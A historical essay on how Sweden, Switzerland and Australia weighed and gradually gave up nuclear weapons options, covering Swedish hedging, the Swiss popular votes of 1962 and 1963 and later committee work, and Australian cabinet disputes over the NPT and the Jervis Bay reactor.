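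At a planning conference in March 1967, FOA's staff treated freedom of action as obsolete and prepared for research on protection alone. Nuclear weapons work fell from 26.5 per cent of the institute's research in 1965–66 to 20 per cent in 1967–68. By the time the government signed the NPT in August 1968, committing Sweden not to build nuclear weapons, the country's researchers no longer expected to build them. FOA's successor now takes part in the worldwide network that monitors nuclear tests, according to OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute.

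### What changed during the wait

Erlander could have foreseen some of the changes that helped the opponents. Thorsson had told him in 1956 that her federation would campaign, so he had good reason to expect organised resistance to grow. The trouble with the reactors was also predictable. Sweden planned to save money by making its plutonium in civilian reactors, so engineers with other priorities would decide how well those reactors suited weapons work. AB Atomenergi, which built them, warned FOA as early as January 1958 that a reactor serving both purposes would be technically and economically worse than one built only for weapons. The military kept returning to the shared reactor because a separate one looked too expensive.

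Other changes were luck from the Swedish point of view. In the 1950s American strategy rested on massive retaliation, the threat to answer an attack with large-scale nuclear strikes at the start of a war. Jonter describes how, after the Kennedy administration moved away from that doctrine, Swedish planners came to expect that armies would use nuclear weapons on a smaller scale and only when particular situations required it. That weakened the argument that a modern army needed them. The United States also made enriched uranium much cheaper, which led Sweden's civilian nuclear program away from the type of reactor best suited to making weapons.

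The treaty was perhaps the largest piece of luck. In 1956 Erlander could hope for progress on disarmament, but he could not have known that the superpowers would agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons twelve years later. If the talks had collapsed, or if West Germany had acquired the bomb, the policy of waiting for international developments would have given supporters of a Swedish bomb their strongest argument yet.

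The role of this luck can be overstated. *Never Say Never Again*, Ariel Levite's article on why so few countries built nuclear weapons, gives the United States most of the credit for creating a political climate that encouraged governments to do without them. If he is right, several of the events that looked fortunate in Stockholm resulted from American policy.

These changes let supporters of the weapon change their position without admitting that they had been wrong. An officer or Conservative politician who had wanted the bomb in 1957 could truthfully say in 1965 that the strategic situation had changed. An early vote against the weapon would have required them to accept defeat while they still believed that Sweden needed it.

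### Hedging, drifting or steering

Levite defines "nuclear reversal" as a government's decision to slow or stop an officially approved nuclear weapons programme. The definition is broad because governments often avoid formally deciding to acquire the bomb until they know they can make it, since an early commitment is politically dangerous and usually unnecessary. For similar reasons, they tend to give the weapon up slowly and announce it only when they have to.

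Levite offers nuclear hedging as an alternative explanation for the behaviour of many states. In his sense, a hedge must be advanced enough for the country to produce weapons quickly and easily. A government that builds suitable reactors while supporting disarmament could be keeping both possibilities open, rather than being confused or dishonest.

Sweden fits the description well between 1958 and about 1962. Its government paid for most of the research that a weapon would require, agreed that it might one day need the result, and removed a rule that stood in the way. Sweden meant to hedge, but its option would have taken more than five years to use, so it would have been of little help in a sudden crisis.

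There is also a case that the government was drifting. The planned date for the first weapon slipped from 1966 to 1972, though no minister had decided to delay it. The 1962 study group named the purchases that would recover most of the lost time, but the government did not make the most important of them. A government determined to keep the option of building a weapon would probably have acted sooner.

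The evidence for deliberate steering towards renunciation is mostly about Erlander. He confided his doubts to Undén in 1961, and five years later his government refused to fund the weapons option. But between those dates it dropped the ban on research into manufacture, which is odd if he was steering towards renunciation. He may have wanted to keep the officers quiet until the project ended, and he may also have been less sure than he told Undén.

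The most likely account combines the three. Sweden hedged until about 1962, then drifted under a prime minister who no longer minded if the option weakened. By 1966 he was deliberately steering policy towards giving up the weapon. This judgement is tentative because research on nuclear reversal depends on good primary evidence, as Levite (2019) warns, and the Swedish evidence is uneven. FOA's technical files are largely open, but Jonter found that they do not show what ministers were thinking when they changed the rules.

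### Switzerland keeps studying, 1969–1988

Sweden began winding down the work that kept its nuclear weapons option open before it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In April 1969, seven months before Switzerland signed, its military department set up a committee to keep the Swiss option open. Stussi-Lauterburg describes the committee's aim as making Switzerland a threshold country, with enough specialist knowledge to build nuclear weapons if circumstances changed. The planners were thinking of a collapse of the NPT, especially if West Germany then acquired nuclear weapons.

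The NPT allowed this, since it does not forbid studies of nuclear weapons. The committee disbanded its scientific advisory council because of ratification, but continued under a slightly altered mandate. A policy paper from this period argued that Switzerland should take every measure the treaty permitted to secure its threshold status for the long term. In 1979 the chief of the general staff ordered the committee to maintain an up-to-date technical study of how to reach that status.

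The committee had a mandate but little money or support. Johann Jakob Vischer, an earlier chief of the general staff, had accepted the closure of the country's heavy-water research reactor as militarily harmless. He also said he could not clearly see a will to become a threshold power, at least not in the government. The committee's work competed for a small budget with other projects, including protection against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. The head of arms procurement gradually steered meetings away from practical questions, such as how to trigger a bomb.

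Foreign officials still wanted the studies. In 1985 the West German military attaché asked for copies of some of them, whose authors and titles he already knew. The committee's technical secretary asked permission to give him part of the material in exchange for something from the Germans. It is unclear from the surviving files whether the attaché received anything.

At the end of that year the committee's chairman, Gérard de Loes, asked the defence minister to have the government confirm that it still wanted Switzerland to be a threshold country. The minister was unenthusiastic, and de Loes began to consider closing the committee. In 1987 a member of parliament asked whether the committee still existed and, if so, why. The government confirmed that the committee existed but had not decided whether to extend its term. The committee then voted, with one abstention, to dissolve itself, and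 the minister ended it on 1 November 1988.

The Swiss hedge therefore lasted nineteen years after signature and eleven after ratification, partly because it cost so little. Swedish officers needed 50 million kronor to make their option usable, so their government had to make a choice. The Swiss committee asked for so little that ministers could ignore it for years. With so little money, Switzerland was maintaining a set of studies rather than a real ability to build weapons quickly.

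### When delay ends in restraint

Postponement alone does not lead to restraint. French governments also put off a formal decision while technical work continued, and France tested a bomb in 1960. The order of events in Sweden suggests that three conditions explain why it gave the weapon up instead.

One reason postponing the decision led to giving the weapon up was that nobody could enforce a deadline. The party board had named 1958 and the committee had named 1963, but only as dates for reconsidering the decision, and the government could let them pass. A binding date would have forced a vote regardless of opinion at the time, and supporters of the weapon might have won a vote in 1956 or 1959.

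The delay also had to be acceptable to everyone who could have reopened the dispute. Sweden had strong conventional forces and faced no attack, so officers could wait without feeling that the country was defenceless. The protection programme gave the researchers work. If Sweden had faced a serious threat in 1961, supporters of the weapon would have had much less reason to be patient.

Finally, postponing the decision could turn into giving the weapon up only if Sweden would lose the option to build it without further spending. In 1955 that was not yet the case, because scientists abroad were publishing results that brought a Swedish bomb closer at no cost to Sweden. Once Sweden needed heavy water and a reprocessing plant, the government had to approve the money for both, so it could end the project by not funding a budget request.

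## The Swiss popular votes of 1962 and 1963

Swiss opponents of the bomb forced two popular votes, in 1962 and 1963, and lost both by wide margins. These were the only direct popular votes on a question about nuclear weapons in Sweden, Switzerland or Australia, so the results are some evidence against the view that democratic pressure restrained the three countries.

### The statement of July 1958

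In May 1958 representatives of several organisations founded the Swiss Movement against Atomic Armament and decided to launch a popular initiative to ban atomic weapons. Bolliger (2010), in *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot*, a short history of the first vote, notes that prominent Social Democrats took part.

The Federal Council published its own position on 11 July. It appealed to a centuries-old tradition of defence and declared that the army needed the most effective weapons, including nuclear ones, to preserve Swiss independence and neutrality. But it only instructed the military department to keep studying the question and to submit a report and a proposal at a suitable time.

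The statement cannot have caused the ban initiative, which the movement had decided on two months earlier. But it gave the campaigners a definite policy to oppose before they began collecting signatures in October. The New York Times reported that the Swiss would seek atomic weapons, and many people in Switzerland also took the statement as a decision to acquire them. In August the Federal Council explained that it had decided only to keep examining the matter.

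The Federal Council's later conduct supports the cautious reading. Ministers were publicly defending the option of acquiring nuclear weapons, but they would not let their own general explore it abroad. In March 1960 the chief of the general staff, Jakob Annasohn, asked permission to seek commercial offers for nuclear weapons from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and to propose cooperation on testing to France and Sweden. According to Stussi-Lauterburg, the Federal Council refused and ruled that any such enquiry would need a new, separate decision.

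### Two initiatives from a divided left

The movement handed in its initiative on 29 April 1959. The Swiss Federal Council's *Message du Conseil fédéral à l'Assemblée fédérale* (1962) puts the number of valid signatures at 72,807. Nearly 40 per cent came from the French-speaking cantons of Geneva, Vaud and Neuchâtel. The initiative would have added an article to the constitution forbidding anyone to make, store or use nuclear weapons of any kind, or their essential components, on Swiss territory, or to import them or transport them through the country.

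The Social Democrats could not agree on the proposed ban. Some of their best-known members had helped found the movement, but the party's right wing then publicly rejected the ban. Leading trade unionists and Social Democrats also issued the "Declaration of the Thirty-Six", in which they said that a ban could only leave free peoples defenceless against the Soviet bloc. In October 1958 the party held a special congress in Lucerne to settle the dispute. The delegates rejected the ban and launched a separate initiative, under which any decision to equip the army with nuclear weapons would require a popular vote. The party submitted this initiative on 24 July 1959 with 63,565 valid signatures.

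Much like postponement in Erlander's party, this compromise let Swiss party members who disagreed about the weapon agree that somebody else should decide later. But the Swiss Social Democrats had much less power. Erlander led his government and needed his party's votes to stay in office. The Swiss party's divisions did not threaten the government, because the party had no ministers in 1958 and held only two of the seven seats on the Federal Council from the end of 1959.

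The party's initiative also reached the authorities about three months after the initiative for a ban. Swiss law required Parliament to deal with initiatives on the same constitutional subject in the order they arrived. Voters would therefore decide on the ban first, and if they rejected it, the government could cite that result against the party's milder proposal.

### The ban: armed neutrality against the Red Cross

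In July 1961, the Federal Council advised rejecting the ban. It found that nothing in international law, ethics or Swiss neutrality ruled out nuclear weapons, and judged that the danger to the Swiss population from their use would be not much greater than in a conventional war. It added that no decision to acquire them was imminent. The smaller chamber of Parliament, the Council of States, agreed unanimously. In the larger National Council, only six members supported the ban.

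The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Verbot der Atomwaffen* (1961), the record of the National Council's debate, gives the fullest version of the case against the proposed ban. Von Greyerz, speaking for the committee majority, argued from armed neutrality. International law obliged Switzerland to defend its neutral territory, he said, and being armed could only mean having the best weapons available. He also argued on moral grounds that Swiss freedom depended partly on the United States, and not only the Soviet Union, having the bomb. If the Swiss renounced such weapons to keep their consciences clear, he said, they would be leaving the hard part of defence to others.

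Von Greyerz said that Moscow was directing or inspiring a worldwide campaign against Western nuclear weapons, and that the Swiss movement was serving it without meaning to. He did not accuse the campaigners of being communists. The timing helped him, because the Soviet Union had ended its pause in nuclear testing and exploded the first bomb of a new series while his committee was meeting.

The movement's speakers argued that Switzerland, as a neutral country and the birthplace of the Red Cross, should not seek atomic bombs, and that acquiring them would breach its neutrality and draw it towards NATO. They called a nuclear defence of the country collective suicide. They thought a small state's bomb would frighten nobody and would make Switzerland a target, an objection that Swedish leaders also came to accept.

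At the national level, the movement's only allies were the Swiss Peace Council and the communist Party of Labour. The Swedish campaign AMSA had kept communists off its platforms, but in Switzerland the Party of Labour openly recommended a yes vote, so the movement could only deny the charge of helping Moscow and insist that its motive was pacifism. The Officers' Society campaigned hard for a no vote, and the churches and scientists were divided.

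The Social Democratic Party also recommended a no vote, but its sections in Ticino and in every canton with a French-speaking majority recommended a yes vote. On 1 April 1962 voters rejected the ban by 537,138 to 286,895.

### The second initiative: who should decide

The Federal Council had waited for that result before responding to the Social Democrats. In June 1962 it said in its *Bericht des Bundesrates an die Bundesversammlung über das Volksbegehren* (1962) that the people and the cantons had now agreed to keep the option of nuclear weapons open. The only remaining question was who should decide. A 1907 law gave Parliament the final decision on the army's weapons, and the government saw no reason to change this. It expected small nuclear weapons to count as ordinary arms soon, and feared that a compulsory vote would cause a fatal delay. It also warned that scientists and companies would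 be unlikely to begin expensive development work if voters might reject the result.

The National Council's committee was less sure. In September it split 11 to 11 on whether to ask the government to examine a compromise, and its chairman, Alfred Borel, broke the tie in favour. Under the compromise, the first decision to acquire nuclear weapons would be subject to an optional referendum, which takes place only if enough citizens or eight cantons demand one. The Social Democrats were willing to withdraw their initiative in exchange.

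The government rejected the middle course in November, a few weeks after the worst of the Cuban missile crisis. It did not want to expose the decision to the passions of a referendum campaign. It also thought that voters might decide wrongly out of ignorance if officials kept the details of a weapon secret, but that if officials published them, the supplier might refuse to deliver or an enemy might learn too much. The committee then voted 12 to 11 against the plan.

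The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Ausrüstung der schweizerischen Armee mit Atomwaffen* (1962) records both sides' answers. Supporters of the middle course said that voters would decide only on the principle, for which public information was enough. On speed, they said that an ordinary purchase would take a long time anyway, and that the government could use its emergency powers in a crisis. Hayoz, speaking for the majority, called this argument not quite honest, because its supporters promised the people a decision while planning to exclude them when it mattered.

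Ten committee members proposed the optional referendum in a motion. They included the Social Democratic president, Walther Bringolf, but also von Greyerz, who had led the case against the ban, and Willi Bretscher, the editor of the Neue Zürcher Zeitung. Some politicians who wanted to keep the nuclear option were thus willing to give voters a say over it. The motion won too little support among the parties of the centre and right, and Parliament put the original initiative to a vote and advised voters to reject it.

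The campaign that followed was bitter. According to Bolliger (2010), in *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament*, the Social Democrats campaigned without enthusiasm in German-speaking Switzerland, where they did not even print their own poster. They argued that it made no sense to let citizens vote on minor matters but not on this one, and that the authorities too often followed the army leadership uncritically. The Mirage affair greatly strengthened that complaint a year later. The movement campaigned vigorously and issued a pamphlet titled "Trust in Democracy!", though it also repeated its objections to the weapon itself.

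Opponents asked voters to trust their politicians. They also claimed that the initiative was a disguised second attempt at a ban, and that enemies of the state were again behind it. On 26 May 1963 voters rejected it by 451,238 to 274,061.

### Where the votes came from

An initiative also needed a majority of the cantons, with each half-canton counting as half a vote. In 1962 four cantons accepted the ban, and fifteen cantons and all six half-cantons rejected it. In 1963 the same four cantons and the half-canton of Basel-Stadt accepted the second proposal. The table covers the cantons that accepted either proposal and a selection of the others. Its figures for 1962 come from the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Votation no 199* (1962), and those for 1963 come from the Swiss Federal Council's *Rapport du Conseil fédéral à l'Assemblée fédérale* (1963).

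| Canton | Main language | Yes 1962 (%) | Turnout 1962 (%) | Yes 1963 (%) | Turnout 1963 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuchâtel | French | 70.7 | 55.7 | 69.5 | 46.2 |
| Vaud | French | 63.7 | 42.1 | 59.2 | 31.6 |
| Geneva | French | 60.5 | 37.7 | 64.6 | 47.0 |
| Ticino | Italian | 52.8 | 36.5 | 55.9 | 32.6 |
| Basel-Stadt | German | 47.0 | 38.8 | 52.0 | 33.5 |
| Bern | German | 37.8 | 47.2 | 42.3 | 40.7 |
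| Valais | French | 37.2 | 39.2 | 33.4 | 49.5 |
| Zurich | German | 32.1 | 70.7 | 36.9 | 60.5 |
| Fribourg | French | 30.6 | 54.3 | 36.8 | 30.3 |
| Aargau | German | 28.8 | 79.5 | 33.2 | 74.6 |
| Lucerne | German | 16.2 | 49.8 | 15.6 | 43.1 |
| Obwalden | German | 6.2 | 49.4 | 6.4 | 41.1 |
| Switzerland | | 34.8 | 55.6 | 37.8 | 48.8 |

In 1962, 55 per cent of voters in the five mainly French-speaking cantons voted yes, compared with 30 per cent in the mainly German-speaking ones. In 1963 the figures were 54 and 34 per cent. Language does not fully explain the results, since Fribourg and Valais, both mainly French-speaking, voted no both times.

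Turnout was lower in the four cantons that accepted the ban, at 42 per cent against 59 per cent elsewhere, partly because some German-speaking cantons, including Aargau, made voting compulsory. The lower turnout did not decide the result. If those four cantons had matched the turnout of the others, and their yes and no votes had split as they did, they would have reduced the deficit of 250,000 votes by only about 12,000.

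The cantonal majority would have been even harder to win. To carry twelve of the twenty-two cantonal votes in 1962, the movement would have needed cantons such as Thurgau, where almost three-quarters voted no.

The Social Democrats' change of position is a rough test of how much the party's divisions had hurt the yes side. The national party opposed the first initiative and supported the second, which was also milder. In the German-speaking cantons, where the party's advice had changed, the number of yes votes still fell slightly, from about 198,000 to 196,000. The yes share rose only because about 77,000 fewer people voted no. The party's support did not bring out a large group of voters who had been waiting for its approval, though a united and energetic party might have done better.

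Only men took part, because Swiss women could not vote in federal ballots until 1971. It is hard to guess whether women would have changed the outcome, since the gap between men and women in the Malmö surveys had disappeared by March 1960.

### What the voters decided

Voters could reject the 1962 proposal without wanting a Swiss bomb. Von Greyerz had told Parliament that acquiring nuclear weapons was not yet at issue, since the great powers would not sell them and small states could not yet make them. Someone who disliked the weapon could still refuse to give it up for good while other countries might acquire it. In 1963 someone could vote no simply because he trusted Parliament more than a referendum to make the decision. Most voters chose not to restrict the government, but the results do not show how many wanted it to acquire nuclear weapons.

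The Swiss campaigners were therefore in a worse position than their Swedish counterparts, because they had to change the constitution to gain anything, while the default in Sweden had favoured opponents of the bomb since 1958. If the Swiss campaigners had won in 1963, they would have created a new way to block nuclear weapons. Judging by the government's own warning about scientists and companies, this might have discouraged weapons work long before any vote on the weapon itself.

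The two refusals did not change the law, but they gave the government a political mandate to keep the nuclear option. When Switzerland joined the August 1963 treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests, Bretscher assured the National Council that the country could still pursue the question of its own nuclear armament. The most detailed Swiss plans for nuclear weapons followed over the next nine months. Voters had heard that only smaller weapons aimed at military targets were under consideration, but the bombs that planners requested in May 1964 were much larger than that suggested.

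The votes also revealed opposition that Parliament had barely represented. About 3 per cent of the National Council had supported the ban, compared with 35 per cent of voters and a majority in four cantons. Borel had warned that simply refusing any change might deepen misunderstandings between German-speaking Switzerland and the French- and Italian-speaking regions. A government that later asked for money to build the weapon could have expected a serious fight. There is little sign, though, that ministers had this in mind in 1964, when they cut the general staff's research request to a single expert. The Mirage affair had broken out only weeks earlier and is a much more immediate explanation.

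### Did a new idea of neutrality close the option?

The political scientist Ursula Jasper argues that gradual political and cultural changes in Swiss society altered what people understood by defence and neutrality, and that these changes eventually ruled out nuclear weapons. She disagrees with writers such as T. V. Paul, who explain the Swiss case mainly by the rise and fall of outside threats. She bases her argument on public government statements from 1958 to 1969 and about sixty publications by private groups.

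The two campaigns support part of her argument. Both sides claimed to be defending neutrality, so a commitment to neutrality did not by itself settle whether Switzerland should have a bomb. That depended on which interpretation of neutrality prevailed. In 1962 the official interpretation was that a neutral country must be as strong as possible, but by 1969 the government was prepared to sign a treaty renouncing nuclear weapons.

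The timing fits a general change in Swiss ideas less well. The government refused the general staff's request in June 1964, just over a year after the second vote, in which 62 per cent of voters had still sided with the defenders of the nuclear option. The yes share had risen by only three points since 1962, even though the question was milder. A change in ideas could hardly have caused the refusal unless it happened very quickly. The government had also been cautious before any such change, as it turned down Annasohn's enquiries in 1960.

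Jasper's explanation works better for the years after 1964. The Mirage aircraft scandal can explain why ministers refused money that summer, but it does not easily explain why they did not resume the project after the scandal had passed. Jasper herself links the change in ideas to the scandal, which she thinks ended the army's standing as the country's sole provider of security. The scandal may therefore have stopped the planning, and new ideas may have kept it from resuming. The older view still survived in part of the administration, where a committee worked to preserve the nuclear option until 1988.

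Her sources also limit what she can establish. Official statements and pamphlets are good evidence of how people justified a policy in public, but weaker evidence of why ministers adopted it. *Switzerland*, Zogg's chapter on the country and the NPT, gives a broader explanation, in which international, domestic, bureaucratic and military developments happened to coincide.

### A third initiative

The Swiss will probably vote on nuclear weapons again. In December 2025 campaigners submitted an initiative, with 105,674 valid signatures, that would require Switzerland to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty, negotiated in 2017, bans its members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use such weapons. The government had decided against joining in 2018, 2019 and 2024.

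On 1 April 2026, exactly 64 years after the first vote, the Federal Council recommended rejecting the initiative without a counter-proposal. The Swiss Federal Council's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Initiative* (2026) argues that Swiss membership in the treaty would be symbolic because no nuclear-armed state and none of their military allies has joined. It adds that membership could make cooperation with important security partners harder, and that a constitutional rule would leave future governments less flexibility.

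The wish for flexibility recalls 1961, but the Federal Council now says that it wants a world without nuclear weapons and regards the NPT as the best way towards one. It no longer asks to keep a Swiss weapon possible, and it does not list neutrality, which both sides cited in 1962, among its published reasons.

The government told the foreign ministry to send Parliament a formal dispatch on the initiative by autumn 2026. Parliament must consider the initiative before the vote.

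## The fight inside the Australian government, 1956–1973

Australians never voted on nuclear weapons, and few campaigned against an Australian bomb. Ministers, military officers and officials did most of the arguing, largely in secret. Opponents of the bomb held posts from which they could delay it, chiefly in the Prime Minister's Department, the Treasury and the Department of External Affairs (the foreign ministry).

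A conservative coalition of the Liberal Party and the smaller Country Party governed Australia from 1949 to 1972, but its policy on nuclear weapons changed several times, most sharply when it changed prime ministers.

### Scherger asks Britain for bombs

Air Marshal Frederick Scherger, the chief of the air staff, was the most persistent advocate of acquiring nuclear weapons. In March 1957 Menzies and two of his ministers asked Scherger's British counterpart, Sir Dermot Boyle, whether Britain could supply them. Boyle thought there was little hope, but he suggested that Australia make a formal request. Walsh found that the Defence Department's proposal to open talks then sat in the Prime Minister's Department for eight months.

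Scherger did not wait for it, and in August he asked Boyle informally about buying tactical nuclear weapons, probably without Menzies's knowledge. Boyle was now encouraging, and wrote in September that the British chiefs of staff would support a sale if Australia decided to build up a nuclear bomber force. They had a commercial motive, since a country that bought British bombs would probably buy British aircraft to carry them.

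Macmillan's visit in January 1958 gave the Defence Department a deadline, and Menzies raised the subject with him. Macmillan replied that the United States wanted no more nuclear powers, and he offered information instead of warheads. Eight days later the Defence Committee, with all three service chiefs in favour, asked the government to try again. After a second conversation between the prime ministers on 11 February, the committee retreated and wanted more information before saying whether a nuclear capability was even desirable.

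The officers apparently kept talking to their British contacts, which infuriated Menzies. In April 1958 he had his defence minister, Philip McBride, forbid the Defence Committee and the chiefs of staff to start any discussion with the British about obtaining nuclear weapons without McBride's specific approval. Later that year Scherger went to London. The air minister had assured Menzies that Scherger would only collect information, but Scherger raised the purchase of nuclear weapons anyway and suggested that Australia might pay for the weapons it used.

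By then Menzies's own position was less clear. In August 1958 he told a visiting British minister that he had no ambition for Australia to have strategic nuclear weapons, but that having some tactical ones "would be inescapable". When Macmillan wrote soon afterwards offering to take matters further, Menzies answered that the question of possession did not arise at that stage. The cabinet rejected a proposal for tactical weapons in 1959, according to *Isotopes and Identity* (Hymans 2000), a study of how Australian leaders saw their country and the bomb. That November it declined even to ask for information from a planned round of British tests in Australia, on the principle that only a few major powers should have nuclear weapons.

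### The request of June 1961

In 1961 Britain was trying to revive talks on a nuclear test ban, and asked whether it could offer the Soviet Union listening posts in Australia, where Britain had tested its own bombs. Menzies told his cabinet to ask for a commitment in return. If important countries in the Pacific or Indian Ocean region acquired nuclear weapons, Britain would share its know-how or, preferably, let Australia draw on the British stockpile.

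The cabinet agreed on 13 June. Menzies then asked Macmillan for either full manufacturing data or, as a more practical arrangement, ready-made weapons. Macmillan was sympathetic but said he would have to consult the Americans. The Australians were about to send Washington a letter with the same proposal when the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing on 1 September. They held the letter back, and Menzies asked Macmillan to wait for a better time.

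This request is hard to reconcile with Menzies's earlier reluctance. Richard Broinowski, a former Australian ambassador, offers the simplest explanation in *Australian nuclear weapons*, that Menzies was responding sarcastically to a bizarre request. But Menzies obtained a cabinet decision first and prepared to repeat his request to the American secretary of state, which a prime minister who was being sarcastic would not usually do.

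Hymans thinks the cause was fear of China. A week before the cabinet met, an intelligence report for the chiefs of staff said China might explode a nuclear device by the end of the year, sooner than the Americans expected. China did not, and later reports were less alarming. In 1963 Menzies joined the treaty banning all but underground tests without asking for anything in return. On this account, he wanted a firmer British guarantee, under which Australia would receive weapons in a major war, rather than a permanent arsenal under Australian control.

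The timing of the intelligence report supports Hymans, but his comparison with the 1963 treaty is less convincing. That treaty required no listening posts on Australian soil, so Menzies had less to bargain with. The request for manufacturing data is also hard for Hymans to explain, because a country that wants only a guarantee doesn't need it. But Menzies preferred the stockpile, and he asked for help only if the region went nuclear. He probably wanted to be sure of getting weapons if that happened, and would otherwise rather have done without them.

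### After China's test

China tested its first bomb in October 1964, the kind of event Menzies had named three years earlier, but he did not renew the request. A year later his cabinet ordered a study of the nuclear option, including the cost of making weapons in Australia, but postponed any action. From April 1965 the government sent combat troops to Vietnam, partly to keep the United States committed to Australia's defence.

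Britain was starting to reduce its forces in Asia, and Australians who still wanted a bomb began to think seriously about making one. Influence so passed from the air force to the Australian Atomic Energy Commission and its chairman, Philip Baxter, an English-born chemist who had worked on the wartime Manhattan Project. In the discussions before Macmillan's visit in 1958, Baxter had proposed a plutonium plant at Mount Isa in Queensland, with Britain as a partner, but the government preferred to try to buy finished weapons. Weapons work would have brought his commission more money and larger programmes, but Baxter also believed Australia should have a bomb regardless of any benefit to the commission.

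Menzies retired in January 1966, and his successor, Harold Holt, was no more willing to give Baxter what he wanted. That year the minister for national development, who oversaw the commission, proposed a power reactor that could also have served a weapons programme. The Prime Minister's Department and, most likely, the Treasury opposed it, and the cabinet turned it down.

Holt's ministers took care to keep the weapons option open. When the United States asked to transfer the inspection of Australia's nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, some of them preferred to close the main research reactor. They agreed only after defence officials assured them that inspections would not directly affect a weapons programme. In May 1967 Holt commissioned another study of an independent nuclear capability, and that December he disappeared while swimming.

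### Gorton and the treaty

John Gorton, a former fighter pilot, became prime minister in January 1968. He had told the Senate in 1957 that Australia should not rely solely on its allies' deterrent and should secure some atomic or hydrogen defence of its own. The Liberals chose him because the two leading contenders, Paul Hasluck and William McMahon, could not gather enough votes, and because many members wanted a fresh face after almost twenty years in office. His support for nuclear weapons was not a reason for the choice, and the coalition had not decided that it wanted them.

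He had to deal with the Non-Proliferation Treaty almost at once. According to *From Ambivalence to Influence* (2004), an article on Australia's part in the negotiations, the government had started an urgent review of its nuclear policies in early 1967, when a treaty began to look likely and the United States expected Australia to sign.

Official advice became more hostile to the treaty as it moved up the hierarchy. In February 1968 the Defence Department's joint planners concluded that Australia should be prepared to sign. In March a more senior working group recommended signing only with qualifications and possible amendments. When the Defence Committee met on 21 March, its chairman, Sir Henry Bland, also from the Defence Department, argued against the treaty altogether.

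James Plimsoll, the head of External Affairs, had spoken first at that meeting. He argued that the treaty would restrain other countries, especially Indonesia, and that Australia needed close ties with the United States because it could not build a credible deterrent. Baxter and Lenox Hewitt, the new head of the Prime Minister's Department, replied that Australia could build one if it wanted to, and they objected to foreign inspectors. Bland took their side and said the Americans could not expect Australia to go along with them on everything.

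Gorton was as blunt with the Americans. The Nautilus Institute's *Australia nuclear proliferation history* quotes an April 1968 cable in which the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, reported meeting "a full battery of reservations" about the treaty. On 1 May, the United States gave Australia a written assurance that the treaty would not weaken its existing defence commitments, and the Department of External Affairs used the assurance to argue its case.

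Two coalitions had formed within the government. Gorton and the ministers for defence, supply and national development wanted to stay out of the treaty and build a nuclear industry that could eventually make weapons. The ministers for external affairs and the treasury opposed them, and dissenters in the Defence Department supported the opposition. *Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1945–1974* (Reynolds and Lee 2013), the official collection of documents, traces the same division. In a review of the collection for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Broinowski judged that External Affairs had neither the technical knowledge nor the influence to win such arguments, and that Baxter and his ally, the physicist Ernest Titterton, manipulated ministers who knew little about the technology.

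By mid-1969 a majority of the cabinet opposed the treaty but preferred leaving it unsigned to rejecting it openly. The divided cabinet took no action for almost two years. Each side could block the other in cabinet, so External Affairs could not get the treaty signed and Gorton could not get an open decision to keep the option of building a bomb.

### The reactor at Jervis Bay

Gorton could start building a reactor before settling the argument over the treaty. The official purpose of the planned 500-megawatt station at Jervis Bay, on the coast of New South Wales, was to supply electricity. Bidders had to propose a reactor that would not leave Australia dependent on imported fuel, so the government could present the project as a step towards economic independence. The same requirement would prevent a foreign fuel supplier from interfering with a weapons programme.

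David Fairbairn, the minister for national development, was fairly open about the station's military purpose when he recommended it to the cabinet in August 1969. He estimated that it would produce six tons of plutonium over 25 years, for use in more advanced reactors "or other special purposes", and mentioned its long-term importance for defence. Officials had already calculated that a power reactor programme could yield enough weapons-grade plutonium for 30 bombs a year. Gorton long denied the connection to weapons, but in 1999 he told the Sydney Morning Herald that the reactor could have been used to make an atomic bomb if the government had later decided to build one.

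His government also signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with France that year and joined an American study of using nuclear explosions to dig a harbour at Cape Keraudren. The Americans later abandoned the project. Some observers concluded that Australia had decided to build the bomb. Walsh thinks this goes too far, but regards 1969 as the peak of the effort to make a bomb possible.

The weapons purpose of Jervis Bay was hidden and the station was supposed to supply electricity, so the commission's staff compared the bids on cost and engineering. This caused a problem for Baxter, who wanted the Canadian CANDU, a heavy-water reactor and the most useful of the designs for making bombs. In November 1970 another member of the commission, Maurice Timbs, wrote to him that only a British and a German design deserved further study. Timbs complained that the draft shortlist included the Canadian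 reactor merely because it could run wholly on natural uranium.

Timbs added that the commission could not object if the government wanted the Canadian reactor "for other reasons". Baxter could not state those reasons, so he had no good answer. The commission's scientists recommended the British design, and Baxter accepted it. The British reactor could produce plutonium in theory, but Keith Alder, one of the scientists, later told Hymans that nobody in their right mind would try to make plutonium in it.

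### Signing without ratifying

Gorton opened his election campaign in October 1969 with a speech announcing the reactor and his opposition to the treaty. The coalition won, but its majority in the House of Representatives fell from about 40 seats to 7. Fairbairn then refused to serve under Gorton. McMahon, who supported the treaty, moved from the treasury to external affairs in November. In February 1970 Gorton announced that Australia would sign the treaty.

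The National Archives of Australia attributes the change to mounting American pressure. Hymans disagrees. He found that President Nixon did not press Australia hard, and resisted when Australian supporters of the treaty, including McMahon, privately asked him to intervene. Walsh gives more weight to the countries that had signed since the campaign speech, among them West Germany, Switzerland and Japan, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive. Japan signed about a week before Australia announced its decision. External Affairs could now argue that Australia was becoming isolated, and Baxter himself later said that fear of isolation did most to persuade officials to recommend signing.

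The result was a compromise in which External Affairs got its signature and Gorton avoided any commitment to ratify. He had disliked this solution when officials first discussed it, and in August 1968 he told the British high commissioner that it was "stupid" to sign a treaty with the intention of not ratifying it. Given that remark, his early signature was more likely the smallest concession he could make to colleagues he could not overrule than a ploy to keep the nuclear option.

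### McMahon suspends the reactor and Whitlam ratifies

Gorton lost the Liberal leadership in March 1971, before the cabinet had chosen a reactor. The immediate cause was a quarrel with his defence minister, Malcolm Fraser, over the army in Vietnam, and was unrelated to the bomb. But Treasury officials had persuaded his successor, McMahon, that electricity from Jervis Bay would cost twice as much as electricity from Australian coal, which made the project's cover story hard to believe. In August McMahon ordered a rigorous review of the costs. They were much higher than expected, and he suspended the project indefinitely. The government had by then spent 1.25 million dollars on roads, services and houses at the site.

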